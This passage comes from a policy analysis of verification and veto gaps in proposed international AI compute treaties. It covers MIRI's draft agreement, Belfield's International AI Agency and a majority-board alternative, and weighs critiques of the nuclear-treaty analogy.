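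The text leaves unclear whether China could also veto the assessment. Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's "decisions". If an assessment counts as one, China could veto the recorders, then veto the conclusion that the old methods are inadequate, and keep its chips running. This is probably the most important gap in the draft, and one sentence exempting such assessments from the veto would close it.

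Even with that sentence, a shutdown would hurt the side with more chips of the affected type. If one weakness in monitoring affected two million American chips and half a million Chinese ones, China might welcome the shutdown. The United States could offer to install the recorders at its own sites anyway, but the draft does not say whether a method that one power has vetoed can still count as verification.

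### A member refuses an inspection at home

Suppose American intelligence reports a hidden cluster in a Chinese industrial park. Under Article X, a state must admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours of the council's call. In the meantime, officials from another party may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. But the council can call an inspection only by consensus, so China can use its seat to block the call. The 24-hour deadline therefore matters mainly for countries without a council seat.

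Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, but they reversed the default so that an inspection needs a vote to proceed. The convention also bars the accuser and the accused from voting. On a council of two, that rule would leave nobody to vote, so no inspection would go ahead under the reversed default, whereas every inspection would under the convention's.

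A quota might work better for two powers that distrust each other. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year without the other's case-by-case consent, though only at sites the treaty listed. MIRI's draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. It could let each council member demand ten of them in the other's territory without a vote. The inspected state also has to approve the individual inspectors, so the two powers would need to agree on a list in advance.

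If the council deadlocks, the draft agreement relies on parallel verification. The United States and China would each verify compliance using their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it receives. Scher and colleagues believe that each power would insist on reaching its own conclusions anyway, and that two efforts provide redundancy. They also point out that no treaty has given an international body intelligence capabilities on the scale this one would need.

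Under this arrangement, Washington would still have evidence after a Chinese veto, which it might not if all the evidence came from international inspectors. However, according to the paper, intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Other countries would also have to trust American or Chinese intelligence, which UNSCOM's history in Iraq would make harder.

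Sharing everything with both powers creates a problem for informants. Article X requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. The same article forbids the body from filtering or withholding any information from the United States and China. An engineer who wanted to report a secret American or Chinese project could not tell which rule would take precedence.

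China might also break the rules openly and expel inspectors from its declared sites. It could then probably block a formal finding against itself, since the draft does not bar a council member from voting in its own case. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) identifies the same weakness in the nuclear system and recommends mechanisms to keep powerful states from shielding themselves.

Article XII lets any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project respond without a finding, using sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. The council reviews an attack only afterwards, and the attacker could block any criticism. The agreement would therefore require China's consent to inspect a warehouse but not to launch an air strike on it, which makes little sense. An attack can also end inspections at sites that inspectors could still visit, as happened in Iran.

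### A member lets an emergency change lapse

Suppose researchers find an algorithm that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten. The director-general immediately lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP because waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, so China can block it by doing nothing.

Washington could still enforce the lower limit on declared training runs after it lapsed. Every run above 10²² FLOP still needs the American inspector's signature, in China as well as in the United States, so Washington could refuse each run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

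No such signature protects a change to the minimum size of cluster that owners must declare. If the director-general had lowered that minimum from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, owners of clusters in between could withdraw them from monitoring on day 31, when inspectors would have only just registered them.

Scher and colleagues wanted the technical body to act quickly but also wanted a check on overzealous officials who might impose needless restrictions. That worry is reasonable, but it would be safer to keep an emergency change in force until both powers agreed to end it, provided that the director-general could make such changes only to tighten limits and an independent panel reviewed each one within six months.

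The draft does not specify whether China could use its general veto on the first day or would have to wait until the thirtieth. It also does not specify whether the director-general could reissue the same change on day 31. If so, the director-general could keep a temporary rule in force indefinitely, and China would have good reason to complain.

The draft agreement bans research that would greatly reduce the computing power needed for training, to keep better algorithms from weakening the FLOP threshold. If the ban fails, the emergency power is the quickest remedy, but a single council member can make it expire by staying silent.

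### A member blocks the budget or the director-general

The council adopts the budget by consensus. The draft does not say what happens if the council fails to agree on one, and it contains no reserve or penalty for late payment. Only council members contribute to the regular budget, so the technical body would begin with two paying governments. If they paid equal shares, either could halve the body's income by withholding payment, without casting a vote.

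The director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once. Removal requires both powers, which protects an official who has angered only one of them. But the draft names no acting replacement if a term ends without agreement on a successor. Only the director-general can make emergency changes, and the technical body's other proposals also go through that office. A government that wanted to stop new restrictions could wait for the term to end and then reject every candidate. If the two powers never agreed on a first director-general, the technical body might not function at all.

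Parallel verification would limit the damage, because the inspectors who approve training runs represent the United States and China and could probably keep working if the technical body ran out of money. But other governments would then be admitting American and Chinese officials with no neutral organisation to coordinate them, and many would probably object. The draft could avoid much of this by rolling over the old budget and letting the director-general stay on for a limited time.

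### The same challenges under two other designs

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would both promote and police the technology in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He would build it gradually from national regulators and AI safety institutes. It would begin with published documents and remote monitoring, and later try out inspections of data centres. He thinks it would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export the best AI chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's standards.

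Belfield does not give the agency a board or a voting rule. He discusses consensus, majority and weighted voting only for a separate joint project by the United States and its allies to build frontier AI. He expects the US government to make that project's main decisions, because every voting system he considers could lead to deadlock or let the allies outvote the United States.

His text has no direct answer to the four challenges, and the outcome would depend on national law and chip supplies. An ally that rejected a monitoring method or closed its data centres might lose access to new chips. That threat has some force because chips become outdated quickly, but it would work slowly, like any chip embargo. National regulators could also keep working during a fight over the agency's budget.

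The plan works less well if the objector is the United States. Its allies make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them, so they could in theory withhold both, but Belfield notes that America's East Asian allies rely on it for defence against China. A new government can also revoke national rules. His proposal built partly on a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

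A single objector has much less power on a board that decides by majority. Scher and colleagues' draft had a predecessor with such a board, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, without a veto, and ten elected members. Under its Article III, the council spends 24 hours seeking consensus on technical changes and then decides by majority.

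The hypothetical board in the table keeps those rules but uses a reverse vote for inspections. An inspection goes ahead unless 12 of the 15 members vote to stop it, so any four members can make sure it does.

| Challenge | MIRI's draft | Belfield's agency | Majority board with reverse votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method called unlawful | One veto keeps the old method; a shutdown may follow | No voting rule; the objector may lose chip imports | Eight votes are enough to adopt it |
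| Inspection refused at home | The accused can veto it; rival intelligence services keep watching | Needs the state's consent; refusal may cost it chip imports | Goes ahead unless 12 members object, but the state can still lock the gate |
| Emergency change left to lapse | Ends after 30 days | No emergency power; national limits continue | A majority can keep it, but six absentees can prevent a vote |
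| Budget or director-general blocked | One refusal is enough; no fallback | No rule; national regulators continue | One vote cannot block either; six can block an appointment |
| How long verification lasts | No access to a suspected hidden site; 30 days for newly covered clusters; elsewhere until money or cooperation runs out | As long as national law and consent last | Until the objector shuts inspectors out or unpaid dues exhaust the cash |

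The majority board does best against an objector that stays within the rules, but it has gaps too. The earlier draft leaves the budget to a conference of all members but does not say what happens if the conference cannot agree, or who replaces a director-general whose term has ended.

A more serious difficulty is that China might never sign. It would hold one vote of 15 on a council where the United States, Britain and France also had permanent seats. The United States might dislike the arrangement too, because the ten elected members could outvote all the permanent ones. The rule would protect nothing if neither power accepted it, so the reviewer has to ask whether the objector would have joined at all.

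A revision of MIRI's draft could probably improve the result without requiring either power to submit to a majority. Each would have the right to ten inspections in the other's territory, and neither could veto an assessment that monitoring had failed. Both would give up some control but get the same rights over their rival. They would still need to trust the technical body's judgement, which is a lot to ask when its assessment could force a country to shut down its data centres.

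### Do nuclear models mislead?

These designs all borrow from nuclear or chemical treaties, and some critics think the nuclear comparison is a mistake. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejected it early in the debate. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) sets out three differences:

- Nuclear technology matters to governments mostly because of the bomb, while AI has uses throughout the economy.
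- Suppliers can withhold uranium and plutonium, but AI has no input that is as easy to control. Smugglers move chips, China may learn to make equivalent ones, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.
- Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

The essay favours organisations that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

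The IAEA can account for nuclear material, but nobody has an equivalent method for AI capabilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that without one, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's form but lack the knowledge its work depends on.

Belfield replies that a trained model may be intangible, but training one takes physical chips and power. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. He also argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each dual-use nuclear good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

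Belfield tells critics who call the IAEA a failure that most assessments judge it a success. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports him, citing the IAEA's part in exposing undeclared work in Iran and false declarations in North Korea. But *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that the discoveries in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and North Korea still built a bomb after inspectors caught it. The record is better evidence that inspectors can detect cheating than that they can stop it.

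Belfield has the stronger case for today's largest training runs, which need too much equipment and power to hide easily. He concedes that his proposals would be much less persuasive if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. If training efficiency is rising tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the critics' point about inputs grows stronger with time.

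MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research as well as chips for that reason. Inspectors would have to interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. That is a manageable number, but inspectors will learn less from monitoring these people as AI systems do more of the research.

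The chemical industry may be a closer match for a technology with so many civilian uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that researchers see a strong parallel between controlling chips and controlling the ingredients of chemical weapons. It also considers financial regulation, which works through banks, but notes that a company running its own chips may have no such intermediary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds several proposals that combine functions from different organisations for reasons like these.

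All this does little to weaken the tests above. A budget that needs two signatures can fail whether the inspectors count chips, uranium or aircraft. The organisations the critics prefer also have hostile members. Russia lost its seat on ICAO's council in 2022, and in May 2025 it rejected the council's ruling that Russia was responsible for shooting down flight MH17 over Ukraine.

Because AI's value grows gradually with computing power, a training run 10% over the limit gives a state only a small advantage, and few governments would risk a crisis with China or the United States over it. If the only penalty is severe, the board will probably ignore small breaches, and a state could cross the limit a little further each time. The charter could instead prescribe closer monitoring and a lower limit on the state's next run for a small overrun, and keep a chip embargo for large or repeated ones.
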